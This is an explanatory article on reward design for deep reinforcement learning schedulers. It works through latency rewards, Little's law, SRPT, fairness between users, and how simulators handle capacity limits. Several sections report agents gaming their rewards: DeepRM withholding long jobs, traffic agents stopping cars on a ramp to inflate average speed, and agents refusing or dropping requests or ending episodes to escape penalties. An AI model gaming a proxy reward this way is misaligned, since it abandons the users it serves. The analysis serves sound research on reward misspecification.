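# Reward design in deep reinforcement learning for resource allocation: what a total-latency reward leaves out, and how constraints and fairness are put back

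## How does a reinforcement learning agent allocate resources, and why is it rewarded for low total latency?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, makes a series of decisions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the agent to increase the sum of the rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied this method to resource allocation, where many users share something scarce, such as servers, bandwidth or computing time.

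Designers often base the reward on latency, or delay, which is the time from a request's arrival to its completion, including waiting. Under a total-latency reward, the agent receives only the negative of the latency summed or averaged over all requests. Agents trained this way have beaten carefully tuned scheduling rules. But the reward does not reflect who waited or which limits the allocation had to respect.

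The settings differ mainly in what the agent allocates. On a computing cluster, it picks which job runs next and on which machines. In edge offloading, a phone or sensor can compute a task itself or send it to a nearby server, and the agent divides the device's power between computing and sending. In wireless scheduling, transmitters on the same frequency interfere with one another, and the agent sets the power of each.

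### The parts of a learning scheduler

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) presents DeepRM, an early and fairly simple cluster scheduler that has all the standard parts. It schedules jobs on a simulated cluster with two resources, such as processors and memory. Jobs arrive over time, each with a known length and a known demand for both resources. Once started, a job runs without interruption.

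The state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action. In DeepRM, this is a map of the resources already committed over the next 20 time steps, the demands of the first 10 waiting jobs, and a count of the jobs queued behind them. An action either starts one of those 10 jobs or lets the clock advance. The agent can start several jobs before the clock advances. The state changes partly because of the agent's actions and partly because new jobs arrive, which the agent does not control.

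The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. DeepRM's policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and about 89,000 adjustable parameters.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and the agent maximises the expected value of the return, which is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 1, a second of waiting lowers the return by the same amount whenever it happens.

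In queueing theory, the capacity of a server is the most work it can do per unit of time, and its load is the share of that capacity that arriving work needs. Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, compute load by dividing each queue's arrival rate by the rate at which the server can finish that queue's jobs, and adding the results. One server in their tests receives two streams of 0.9 jobs each per unit of time and can finish 2 jobs per unit of time, so its load is 0.9/2 + 0.9/2 = 0.9. At a load above 1, no policy can keep the queues from growing, and long-run average latency is infinite. Short simulations can still use loads above 1, and Mao and colleagues ran DeepRM at loads from 10% to 190% of capacity.

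Slowdown is latency divided by the job's duration. A job that needs 2 seconds and finishes 6 seconds after it arrived has a slowdown of 3. DeepRM's main objective was to minimize mean slowdown, because minimizing mean completion time biases the solution towards large jobs.

### From single steps to total latency

A job's latency is unknown when the agent acts because it depends on later decisions, so DeepRM gives the agent a reward of −|J| at every time step, where J is the set of jobs in the system, waiting or running. A job that stays for seven steps contributes −7 in all. With γ = 1, the rewards add up to minus the total latency. If the goal is to minimize slowdown instead, each unfinished job j contributes −1/T_j per step, where T_j is its length, and the rewards add up to minus the total slowdown.

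In a small example, one server runs one job at a time, in order of arrival. Job A arrives at second 0 and needs 3 seconds of work, job B arrives at second 1 and needs 1 second, and job C arrives at second 2 and needs 2 seconds.

| Interval (seconds) | Jobs in the system | Latency reward | Slowdown reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | A | −1 | −1/3 |
| 1–2 | A, B | −2 | −4/3 |
| 2–3 | A, B, C | −3 | −11/6 |
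| 3–4 | B, C | −2 | −3/2 |
| 4–5 | C | −1 | −1/2 |
| 5–6 | C | −1 | −1/2 |
| Sum | | −10 | −6 |

A finishes at second 3, B at second 4 and C at second 6. Their latencies are 3, 3 and 4 seconds, which sum to 10, and their slowdowns are 1, 3 and 2, which sum to 6. With a discount factor below 1, the column sums would no longer match these totals. For example, with γ = 0.9 the latency column would sum to about −7.93, and waiting late in the run would be penalized less than waiting early.

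*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes Decima, a later scheduler for Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets. A Spark job consists of many stages that depend on one another. Decima's agent acts at irregular moments, whenever a stage finishes or a job arrives, so its reward multiplies the number of jobs in the system by the time elapsed. After the k-th action, at time t_k, the agent receives −(t_k − t_{k−1})J_k, where J_k is the number of jobs in the system since the previous action. If the agent in the example acted at every arrival and completion, its penalties would be 1×1, 1×2, 1×3, 1×2 and 2×1, again 10 in total.

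Decima's training minimises the time-average of these penalties, which is the average number of jobs in the system. Little's law, L = λW, relates this average to mean latency. The average number of jobs present (L) equals the arrival rate (λ) times the average time a job spends in the system (W). In the example, 10 job-seconds over 6 seconds is an average of 1.67 jobs present. Three jobs in 6 seconds is an arrival rate of 0.5 per second, the mean latency is 10/3 = 3.33 seconds, and 0.5 × 3.33 = 1.67.

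The law holds because adding up the number of jobs present in each second of the table gives the same total, in job-seconds, as adding up the latencies of the individual jobs. Dividing the first sum by the length of the run gives L, and dividing the second gives λW. Since the agent can't influence the arrival rate λ, a policy that halves the average number of jobs also halves mean latency.

The equality holds over a short run only if every job finishes, but over a long run it is enough that the queues do not keep growing. Training episodes are short, and Decima's had to end at random times so that the agent could not push large jobs past the end.

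### How training uses the reward

Both schedulers learn by a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. The agent runs through many simulated episodes, choosing actions at random according to its current probabilities. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that point on to get a return v, and subtracts a baseline b, the average return at the same point in comparable episodes. It then changes the network's parameters θ by

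θ ← θ + η · ∇ log π(s, a) · (v − b)

where π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, the gradient ∇ is the direction in which θ must move to make that action more likely, and η is the step size. Actions that did better than average become more likely, and the others less.

At second 3 of the example, B and C are both waiting. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ and runs B first with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the two orders are equally likely at θ = 0. From that moment on, running B first adds 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 to total latency, and running C first adds 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The returns are therefore −4 and −5, and the baseline is −4.5. At θ = 0, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for choosing B and −0.5 for choosing C, so an episode with B first moves θ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an episode with C first moves it by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. After one of each, with a step size of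 1, θ is 0.5 and the probability of running B first has risen from 50% to 62%.

The real systems do this on a larger scale. DeepRM trained on 100 sets of job arrivals, running 20 episodes per set in each of 1,000 rounds of updates, for a total of two million simulated episodes. Both schedulers compute the baseline only from episodes with the same arrivals, because otherwise a burst of large jobs would make a good decision look bad.

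### Why designers choose this reward

A total-latency reward is appealing partly because it is dense, meaning the agent receives a value at every step. With only a single score at the end of the run, the algorithm would have to determine which of hundreds of decisions had mattered. The reward is also easy to measure, because counting unfinished jobs doesn't require a model of the cluster.

In *Power Allocation for Delay Optimization in Device-to-Device Networks*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set the reward at each time slot to minus the number of packets in all the transmitters' buffers, so an undelivered packet lowers the reward by one in every slot. They had considered rewarding a low average delay among the packets delivered so far, but an agent could score well on that measure by cutting transmission power to the minimum, because no packets would arrive and the measured delay would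 be zero. The buffer count targets queueing time, a component of packet delay that depends heavily on how the agent allocates power.

A pure latency reward also has no weights to set. The reward in *SCALE* (2026), a scheduler for AI agent workflows, combines a bonus for fast execution with penalties for communication and energy, each with its own coefficient. The stated objective is to minimise mean response time, but the paper acknowledges that maximising the reward is not strictly equivalent to this. *A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Computation Offloading* (2025), which presents an edge-offloading design, uses queue length as a proxy for delay, based on Little's law, and adds power consumption, with two weights for each user. Setting those weights means deciding how much delay a unit of power is worth. A reward based on latency alone avoids that decision, which is an advantage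 only if power doesn't matter.

Finally, the reward matches the number that designers report. Mao and colleagues tested this directly by training DeepRM once with each reward and measuring both outcomes at a load of 130%. They compared it with three hand-written rules: shortest job first, a packing rule that picks the jobs whose demands best match the free resources, and a version of the Tetris scheduler, which balances short jobs against tight packing.

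| Scheduler | Mean slowdown | Mean completion time (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepRM, slowdown reward | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, completion-time reward | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris variant | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |
| Packing rule | 12.46 | 27.98 |

Each version of DeepRM performed best on the metric used in its own reward. But the version trained for slowdown did worse on completion time than shortest job first and the Tetris variant, and beat only the packing rule. If an agent trained on one measure of delay can do poorly on a similar one, there is little reason to expect good results on a quantity that the reward leaves out altogether. Some of the gain in slowdown came from holding back large jobs even when there was room for them.

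### Results in 2019 and designs in use since

Decima produced the best-known early result for this approach. On a Spark cluster of 25 worker machines, Mao and colleagues submitted batches of 20 database queries and compared Decima with seven other schedulers. Decima's average completion time was 21% lower than that of the closest competitor, a fair-sharing rule whose weights they had tuned separately for each experiment. When jobs arrived continuously, at a load of about 85%, that rule was the only competitor that could keep up, and Decima's average was 29% lower. During the busiest hours, Decima finished jobs about twice as fast. Most of the gain came from completing small jobs sooner. The paper leaves objectives with strict constraints, such as minimising average completion time while guaranteeing fairness, to future work.

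Pure latency rewards remain in use. Wang and colleagues minimise total queue length in three of their four test networks; in the fourth, one queue counts three times as much as the other. A single scalar objective suits their training method, which needs even less information than REINFORCE. The method randomly changes the neural network's parameters slightly, measures the average cost again, and keeps the change if the cost fell.

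Lodestar, a system that distributes requests to large language models among GPU servers, uses a narrower measure than total latency. *Lodestar* (Lim, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to minus the time until the first token (roughly, the first word) of the answer appears. Lim and colleagues rejected end-to-end latency because it becomes known long after the routing decision and depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance. Mean time to first token was 1.41 times lower than under a strong hand-written rule. Lodestar is not full reinforcement learning. A neural network predicts the reward for each server, and the request goes to the server with the highest prediction, regardless of the effect on later requests. Sending a request to its own best server may therefore push out cached data that many others needed. Lim and colleagues added a separate filter for periods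 when memory is nearly full. A return summed over all requests would, in principle, include the effect on later requests.

Fang and colleagues' wireless design has the closest formal link between reward and objective. They state that, over a long run, maximising the summed reward is equivalent to minimising the delay averaged across all transmitter–receiver pairs, provided that the number of pairs and the packet arrival rate are constant. The result also depends on every pair having the same arrival rate, as it does in their model. By Little's law, the average backlog of pair i is λ_i W_i, its arrival rate times its average delay, so the reward penalises the sum of λ_i W_i over all pairs. With equal arrival rates, this sum is proportional to the plain average of the delays. If one pair had ten times the arrival rate of another, each second of its average delay would reduce the reward ten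 times as much.

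## Who waits longest when only total latency is minimised?

A total-latency reward counts every request, so a policy that maximises it shortens delays more for users who send many requests, and occasional users wait longer. When all requests share one queue, job length matters more than the number of requests a user sends. Long jobs wait because a scheduler can finish several short ones in the same time.

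### Two users sharing one capacity

Suppose two users share a capacity of 14 requests per second. The heavy user sends 9 requests per second on average and the light user sends 1. Each has a separate queue, and the policy decides how much of the capacity each queue gets. If user i has arrival rate λ_i and receives capacity c_i, the average delay is

W_i = 1/(c_i − λ_i)

This formula comes from the M/M/1 queue, a standard model with one server, random arrivals and random service times. A user's delay depends only on their spare capacity, s_i = c_i − λ_i. Ten of the 14 units are needed to keep up with arrivals, so the policy has 4 spare units to distribute.

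By Little's law, the average number of requests in the system is 9/s_1 + 1/s_2, which is the quantity a total-latency reward penalises. Adding spare capacity for user i lowers this number at a rate of λ_i/s_i². At the best split, the rates are equal for both users, since otherwise moving some capacity from one to the other would help. So s_i must be proportional to √λ_i. With λ_1 = 9 and λ_2 = 1, the heavy user gets 3 units of spare capacity and the light user gets 1.

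| Rule for the split | Capacity (heavy, light) | Heavy user's delay | Light user's delay | Mean delay per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest total latency | 12, 2 | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 0.40 s |
| Equal delays | 11, 3 | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
| Capacity proportional to traffic | 12.6, 1.4 | 0.28 s | 2.50 s | 0.50 s |

Equal delays raise the mean by 25%. Starting from equal delays, an extra unit of capacity increases the reward nine times as much if it goes to the heavy user (9/4 against 1/4), so training would quickly move the policy away from equality. A designer who looked only at the mean could not distinguish the last row from the equal-delay row, although the light user waits five times as long in the last row.

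The light user waits three times as long as the heavy user however much spare capacity there is. With a total capacity of 11 instead of 14, the delays would be 1.33 seconds for the heavy user and 4 seconds for the light user. In general, a user's delay is inversely proportional to the square root of its arrival rate, so a user with a hundredth of another's traffic would wait ten times as long. The light user is never starved, because the total delay grows without limit as any user's spare capacity approaches zero, so the best split always leaves every user some spare capacity.

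The inequality arises because total latency weights each user's delay by their number of requests. If the reward used the plain average of the two users' delays, (W_1 + W_2)/2, the best split would give each user 2 units of spare capacity, and both would wait half a second.

The square-root rule is much older than deep reinforcement learning. Kleinrock (1970) derived it in *Analytic and simulation methods in computer network design* for the lines of a computer network, using the early ARPA network as an example, and traced it to his 1964 book. He minimised the average message delay for a fixed budget, weighting each line's delay by its traffic. Each line first receives enough capacity to carry its average traffic. If all lines cost the same per unit of capacity, the remaining capacity is divided in proportion to the square root of each line's traffic. The rule depends on cost rising linearly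 with capacity. When Kleinrock assumed a logarithmic cost, which made large lines cheaper per unit, the best capacities were directly proportional to traffic. That allocation disadvantages light users even more.

The example also assumes that the capacity must be split, as with separate radio channels or reserved machines. If both users could put their requests into one queue, served in order of arrival at the full rate of 14, everyone would wait 1/(14 − 10) = 0.25 seconds on average, which is better for both users than any row of the table. But the scheduler of a shared queue can reduce total latency further by changing the order of service, which makes long jobs wait longer.

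### Shortest remaining time first

Under the shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) rule, the server always runs the job with the least work left. A new job interrupts the current one if it would take less time to finish. With one server and known job lengths, no other rule achieves a lower mean latency.

The three jobs in the earlier example needed 3, 1 and 2 seconds of work and arrived at seconds 0, 1 and 2. Running them in order of arrival gave a total latency of 10 seconds. Under SRPT, job B interrupts job A at second 1, when A still needs 2 seconds. B finishes at second 2, A at second 4 and C at second 6, so the latencies are 4, 1 and 4 seconds, for a total of 9. A, the longest job, finishes one second later so that B can finish two seconds sooner.

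The proof that SRPT is optimal uses the same kind of exchange. If a schedule runs one job while another with less work left is waiting, we can take all the time it gives the two jobs from then on and use it to finish the shorter one first. The earlier of the two completions then happens sooner, the later one happens when it did before, and all other jobs keep their times. Any schedule that departs from SRPT can therefore be improved.

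SRPT reduces mean latency most on busy systems. Mitzenmacher and Dell'Amico (2019) simulated 1,000 queues in *The Supermarket Model with Known and Predicted Service Times*, with each arriving job picking two queues at random and joining the shorter one. At a load of 0.5, switching from order of arrival to SRPT within each queue cut mean latency from 1.27 to 1.13 times the average job length. At a load of 0.9 it fell from 2.62 to 1.69, and at 0.99 from 5.49 to 2.49.

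With several servers, SRPT is no longer always the best rule. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) explains that finishing the smallest jobs first leaves a few large ones, and then some servers sit idle. For example, suppose two servers start with jobs of 1, 1 and 2 seconds, and two more 1-second jobs arrive two seconds later. SRPT runs the two short jobs first, for a total latency of 8 seconds. Starting the long job immediately, alongside a short one, reduces the total to 7 seconds. So a policy that minimises total latency on a cluster will sometimes favour a long job, but only when this saves time for other jobs later.

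SRPT can also starve long jobs. Suppose a 10-second job is waiting at a single server and a new 1-second job arrives every second. The server always has a shorter job to run, so the long one never starts. Never running the long job is also the best policy under a total-latency reward. While the long job waits, two jobs are in the system and the reward is −2 per second. If the server ran it, short jobs would pile up and the backlog would never clear, leaving 11 jobs in the system and a reward of −11 per second from then on.

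This requires short jobs to fill the server completely. If they arrived every 1.25 seconds instead, the long job could run for 0.25 seconds in each gap and would finish after about 46 seconds. In *PSBS*, a paper on scheduling by job size, Dell'Amico, Carra and Michiardi (2014) write that starvation under SRPT seems rare in practice but is still worrying.

### Do long jobs really lose?

Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, argued that these worries were exaggerated. They wrote that SRPT was rarely used because people believed its gains came from penalising large jobs unfairly. They compared it with processor sharing, under which all jobs present get equal shares of the server and jobs of every length have the same expected slowdown. They paid particular attention to heavy-tailed workloads, in which a few very large jobs make up much of the work, and found that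 the unfairness of SRPT was "surprisingly small". Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, applied the idea to web servers and asked whether reordering requests could reduce the expected response time of every request.

Harchol-Balter (2013) proves in *Scheduling* that, if the load is at most 1/2, jobs of every length have an expected latency at least as low under shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) as under equal sharing. This result, the All-Can-Win theorem, holds for one server with random arrivals and any distribution of job lengths (the M/G/1 queue). It concerns the average for each length, so an individual long job can still take longer under SRPT than it would under equal sharing.

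The condition comes from comparing the time a long job saves once it starts running under SRPT with the time it waits to start. Under equal sharing at load ρ, a job of length x takes x/(1 − ρ) on average. Let ρ(t) be the load from jobs no longer than t. Under SRPT, once a job has started and has t seconds of work left, only jobs shorter than t can interrupt it. Each further second of work then takes 1/(1 − ρ(t)) seconds instead of 1/(1 − ρ). Over the whole job this saves at least A/(1 − ρ), where A is the integral of ρ − ρ(t) from 0 to x. The wait before the job first runs averages at most A/(2(1 − ρ)²). The saving is at least as large as the wait whenever 2(1 − ρ) ≥ 1, or ρ ≤ 1/2.

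There is no such guarantee above a load of 1/2. If all jobs have nearly the same length, almost every other job goes ahead of the longest. At a load of 0.9, the longest job takes about 46 times its own length on average under SRPT, compared with 10 times under equal sharing. Large jobs fare much better in heavy-tailed workloads, because the small jobs that overtake them add up to little work. The learning schedulers described so far were mostly tested at loads of 0.85 and above, where the theorem doesn't apply and the outcome for long jobs depends on the workload.

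A scheduler can also get most of the benefit of SRPT while giving each job a guarantee. The fair sojourn protocol simulates equal sharing in the background and runs the real jobs one at a time, in the order in which they would finish in the simulation. *Practical Size-based Scheduling for MapReduce Workloads* (Pastorelli, Barbuzzi and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with jobs of 30, 10 and 10 seconds that arrive at seconds 0, 10 and 15. Under equal sharing, their latencies work out at 50, 27.5 and 27.5 seconds. Under the protocol they are 50, 10 and 15 seconds, so the mean falls from 35 to 25 seconds without delaying the long job. SRPT would produce the same schedule here.

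Dell'Amico and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds for any reference schedule, not only equal sharing. By the time a job finishes in the reference, all the jobs ahead of it have finished too. The new schedule works on that job and those ahead of it before any others, so it can't finish them later. The guarantee requires exact job lengths. If the scheduler badly underestimates a large job, the estimate of its remaining work reaches zero while the job is still running, and no new arrival can interrupt it.

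### What trained agents did

Mao and colleagues found that, at a load of 110%, their trained cluster scheduler DeepRM held back a job in 23.4% of time steps even though enough resources were free to run it. More than 99% of the withheld jobs were long, lasting 10 to 15 steps, while 80% of all jobs lasted 1 to 3 steps. Because DeepRM cannot interrupt running jobs, starting a long one could block several short ones that had not arrived yet. Short jobs had a lower slowdown under DeepRM than under the Tetris variant, and long jobs had a higher one.

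Nobody programmed this rule into DeepRM, so the experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn from the reward alone to make long jobs wait. However, Mao and colleagues trained this agent on slowdown, which penalises a wait less for a long job than for a short one. With raw latency, the incentive to hold back long jobs would be weaker but would remain, since one long job can still delay many short ones. The agent also had to run the withheld jobs eventually, because a training episode ended only when every job had finished.

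A more extreme case comes from road traffic. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway where cars join from a ramp. Agents controlled some of the cars, a standard model of human driving controlled the rest, and the reward was the cars' average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. The behaviour changed abruptly above a certain network size, where agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the average commute became much longer.

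If the reward is average speed, keeping one car stopped can increase it. Suppose 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second and one stands still. The average is 23.8. If the stopped car merges and all 21 then drive at 23, the average is 23. A stopped car lowers the average by the same amount whether it stands there for a minute or an hour.

The true goal in this experiment was short commutes with little acceleration, and average speed was a stand-in for commute time. Had the reward been minus the total commute time, the penalty for the stuck car would have grown with every second, so the result is not evidence against latency rewards in particular. It illustrates a problem with aggregate rewards in general. An agent can increase its reward by abandoning one user if the loss from doing so is bounded and the others gain enough. Larger networks were better at finding such solutions.

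Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same traffic simulator and took minus the total commute time of all vehicles as the true reward. Human-like driving scored −2.28 thousand, while agents trained only on average speed blocked the ramp and scored −57.4 thousand, about 25 times worse. Average speed had looked like a reasonable proxy before training because, under human-like driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes.

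Laidlaw and colleagues then added a penalty for reaching situations that were rare under human-like driving, such as a car standing on the ramp indefinitely. At the best penalty strength, the score rose to −1.15 thousand, twice as good as human-like driving. Training directly on total commute time, the equivalent of a total-latency reward, scored −0.93 thousand, the best of the options tested in this environment. The penalty is useful mainly when the true goal is hard to measure, and it needs an existing policy that treats everyone tolerably.

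### Fairness without a fairness term

Some rewards protect users even without a fairness term, because giving more to any one user brings diminishing returns. In the two-user example, each extra unit of spare capacity shortens a user's delay by less than the one before, so the light user always keeps some. Data rates in wireless networks behave similarly, since doubling a signal's power less than doubles the rate.

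Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026) tested agents on this kind of problem in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*. At each step, a base station chose a power of 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts for each of three users, whose channel quality varied at random. The reward was the sum of the users' data rates minus 0.1 per watt, with no term for fairness. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when all users receive the same rate and 1/3 when one of three users receives everything.

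One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each combination of power levels. Another was a neural bandit, which predicts only the immediate reward. This is enough here because the power chosen in one step does not affect the channels in the next. The table gives means over ten training runs with different random seeds, plus the standard deviation across runs for Jain's index.

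| Method | Total rate, no interference | Jain's index, no interference | Total rate, interference | Jain's index, interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 2.72 | 0.738 ± 0.194 | 1.27 | 0.592 ± 0.077 |
| Neural bandit | 4.01 | 0.920 ± 0.002 | 1.77 | 0.333 ± 0.001 |
| Equal power (2 W each) | 3.07 | 0.910 ± 0.002 | 1.29 | 0.671 ± 0.004 |
| Random power | 2.22 | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 1.14 | 0.531 ± 0.004 |

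Without interference, the DQN was on average somewhat fairer than random allocation and clearly less fair than equal power. Iradukunda and colleagues attribute this partial fairness to the shape of the rate function, since raising a low rate adds more to the reward than raising a high one. However, fairness varied so much across seeds that a single trained DQN could be about as fair as equal power or less fair than random allocation. The three users were statistically identical, so any lasting gap between them was an accident of training, and the disadvantaged user changed from seed to seed.

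The neural bandit's index of 0.920 is weaker support than it looks, because the users were not really competing. The station had no shared power budget, and even on the worst possible channel the third watt adds about 0.116 to the rate for a penalty of only 0.1. Sending at full power to everyone is therefore always optimal, and the bandit's total rate and energy use match that policy. Iradukunda and colleagues used water-filling, a classical method, to divide a fixed 9 watts so as to maximise the total rate. This is a better test, and its index was 0.813. When power was scarce, diminishing returns kept the allocation fairly even, though less even than under equal power.

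When the users' signals interfered with one another, power given to one user lowered the others' rates. The bandit served one user per step, and its index fell to 0.333, the minimum for three users. The index was computed at each step and then averaged, so it would be this low even if the users took turns. The bandit's total rate of 1.77 is about what a station would achieve by always sending at full power to the user with the strongest channel at that moment. Always sending to the same user would yield only about 1.12.

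The three users had equally good channels on average, so each would get about a third of the turns under such a rule. A user at the edge of the cell, with a permanently weaker signal, would rarely have the strongest channel and so rarely get a turn.

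## What happens to capacity limits and unserved requests that the reward leaves out?

A total-latency reward does not include capacity limits, so an agent trained on it alone will exceed a limit whenever doing so shortens delays, unless the physical system or the simulator enforces that limit. The reward also covers only the requests that the designer counts, so an agent can increase it by removing requests from the count without serving them.

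### Three kinds of limit

A hard constraint applies to every allocation. In the two-user example, the two shares can never add up to more than 14 requests per second, a limit the hardware enforces. Other hard constraints exist only in the specification. For example, a network's rules may forbid two transmitters from using the same channel at once, but nothing physical stops them from doing so.

A long-run constraint limits an average or a total, so single steps may exceed the average limit. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an energy budget for battery-powered devices, a quota of licensed spectrum and a minimum throughput for each user. Designers rarely want an energy budget to be enforced by the battery running out, and nothing physical enforces a minimum throughput, which exists only in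 the specification.

Deadlines apply to individual requests, so a low average delay does not ensure that they are met. The physical system doesn't enforce deadlines either, because late answers still arrive unless it discards late requests. In the M/M/1 model with service in order of arrival, a fraction e^(−s_i t) of user i's requests take longer than t seconds, where s_i is the user's spare capacity. At the split with the lowest total latency, the mean delay is 0.40 seconds, but 5% of the heavy user's requests and 37% of the light user's take longer than one second.

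Peng and colleagues specify which limits they leave to the learning agent in several wireless applications. Hardware or a fixed control layer enforces transmit-power limits in emergency networks and collision avoidance in self-driving cars. The agent is responsible for end-to-end latency between connected vehicles and for the energy budget of a drone swarm. A total-latency reward would encourage the agent to reduce latency but not to save energy.

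### When an allocation does not fit

During training, an agent tries many allocations that exceed capacity, and the simulator needs a way to handle them. Suppose the agent in the two-user example proposes 12 units for the heavy user and 4 for the light user, which is 2 more than the server has.

| Simulator's response | Result | Effect on learning under a latency reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the proposal | Nobody gets any capacity in this step | The agent avoids such proposals only because they waste time |
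| Clip it | The heavy user gets 12 and the light user the remaining 2 | Asking for too much costs nothing, and the order of clipping decides who loses |
| Rescale it | The users get 10.5 and 3.5 | Only the ratio matters, so proposing 24 and 8 has the same effect |
| Queue the excess work | The excess waits | The reward penalises the wait |
| Drop the excess work | The excess disappears | Dropping work increases the reward |
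| End the episode | All later penalties disappear | Exceeding the limit can increase the return |

In the cluster scheduler DeepRM, Mao and colleagues treat picking a job that does not fit as a decision to wait, so nothing starts and the clock advances by one step. There is no separate penalty, so the agent loses something only if another job could have started in that step. When no waiting job fits, the agent has no reason to avoid an impossible choice, because it has the same effect as waiting. This is harmless as long as the real cluster handles the choice in the same way. If the cluster tried to start the job anyway, it could run out of memory.

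Other cluster schedulers queue the job. According to *Deep Back-Filling* (2024), designs such as RLScheduler hold the chosen job until enough resources are free and fill the gaps with other jobs in the meantime. The paper's own design instead advances the simulation to the next arrival or completion and gives the agent a negative reward.

*ContainerGym* (Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues, 2023), a simulator based on a waste-sorting plant, treats violations of two capacity limits differently. Containers fill at random rates, and a few processing units must empty them. If the agent tries to empty a container when no unit is free, the action has no effect and the agent receives a small penalty. If a container overflows, the episode ends with a large penalty, because in the real plant people would have to stop and restart the facility.

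The large penalty would matter even more with a latency reward, which is negative at every step. With five jobs in the system and 100 steps to go, ending the episode would spare the agent about 500 points of negative reward. The penalty would have to exceed that, or the agent would learn to break the limit to end the episode. Projection and action masking avoid the problem by correcting or ruling out allocations that break the limit before they reach the simulator.

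### Requests that leave the count

In the two-user example, suppose the agent may refuse a user altogether and the reward counts only served requests. If it refuses the light user, the heavy user gets all 14 units and waits 1/(14 − 9) = 0.20 seconds on average, so the mean latency falls by half.

| Users served | Mean delay of served requests | Average number of requests in the system | Requests refused per second |
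| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.40 s | 4.0 | 0 |
| Heavy user only | 0.20 s | 1.8 | 1 |
| Light user only | 0.08 s | 0.08 | 9 |
| Neither | none | 0 | 10 |

Refusing the heavy user lowers the mean further. If the reward is minus the number of requests in the system, the best policy is to refuse everyone.

A large enough penalty for each refused request removes the incentive to refuse the light user. Serving both users lowers the reward by 4 points per second, while serving only the heavy user lowers it by 1.8 points plus the penalty for one refused request. The penalty must therefore be more than 2.2 points, equivalent to 2.2 seconds of waiting. This is more than twice the light user's delay of 1 second, because refusing the light user also speeds up each of the heavy user's nine requests by 0.13 seconds.

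The loophole exists only if a request can leave the count without being served. DeepRM's reward avoids it by counting every unfinished job, including those whose details the agent can't see. Mao and colleagues note that this makes learning harder in theory, because the reward depends on information the agent lacks, but that it worked well in practice. Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021) reproduced this design in *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents* and pointed out that jobs beyond the backlog counter's limit do not appear in the state. If the reward covered only visible jobs, the agent could let the others wait without penalty.

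### Dropping work on purpose

Some systems have good reason to drop requests. When a neural network serves a live application, an answer that misses its latency target may be useless. *PARD* (2026) describes how recent systems of this type drop requests that would miss the target, which shortens the queue for the rest. *A Tale of Two Scales* (2024) compares dropping requests when they reach their target, dropping them at three times the target, and never dropping them. The first policy led to the fewest violations because old requests no longer held up new ones.

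This reasoning is weaker for chatbots, where a late answer is still useful. *Revisiting Service Level Objectives and System Level Metrics* (2024) discusses goodput, which counts only the output of requests that meet their targets. Once a request has missed its target, finishing it adds nothing to goodput, so a scheduler that maximises goodput will often abandon it. The paper argues that users would find this unacceptable, because an abandoned request is worse for them than a late one.

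Dropping packets early is a standard way for network routers to keep queues short. *Machine Learning Approaches for Active Queue Management* (2024) surveys agents that set the probability of dropping a packet. Many of their rewards include the drop rate as well as the queueing delay. One listed design rewards only short delays and high use of the link. This discourages the agent from dropping so many packets that the link goes idle, but during an overload it can drop the excess without penalty.

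Dropping tasks also distorts comparisons of schedulers' average delay. Tang and Wong (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing Systems*, simulated 50 mobile devices that could compute tasks themselves or send them to one of five nearby servers. The system dropped any task not finished within one second. Under the basic settings, the trained agents dropped 2% of tasks, and completed tasks had an average delay of 0.52 seconds. When the load rose, the average delay of some competing methods fell because they dropped more tasks, which the average excludes. Tang and Wong warn that, at high load, their method may have a longer average delay than the others because it drops fewer tasks.

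Their agents' reward does include dropped tasks. A completed task receives a penalty equal to its delay in time slots, and a dropped task receives a constant penalty C. The deadline is ten slots, so if C were below 10, a task completed in the last slot would receive a larger penalty than a dropped one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Optimized Task Offloading in Vehicular Fog Computing* (2024) instead gives a bonus of 5 points for each completed task, minus the task's delay. If the number of tasks is fixed and there is no discounting, this ranks policies the same way as a penalty of 5 for each unfinished task. The agent therefore scores higher by leaving a task unfinished if its delay would exceed 5.

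*DeepEdge* (2021) gives its agent +1 for a completed task and −1 for a failed one, with no term for delay. The agent can't gain by failing a slow task, but it has no direct incentive to finish a task sooner than success requires.

### Postponing work past the end of training

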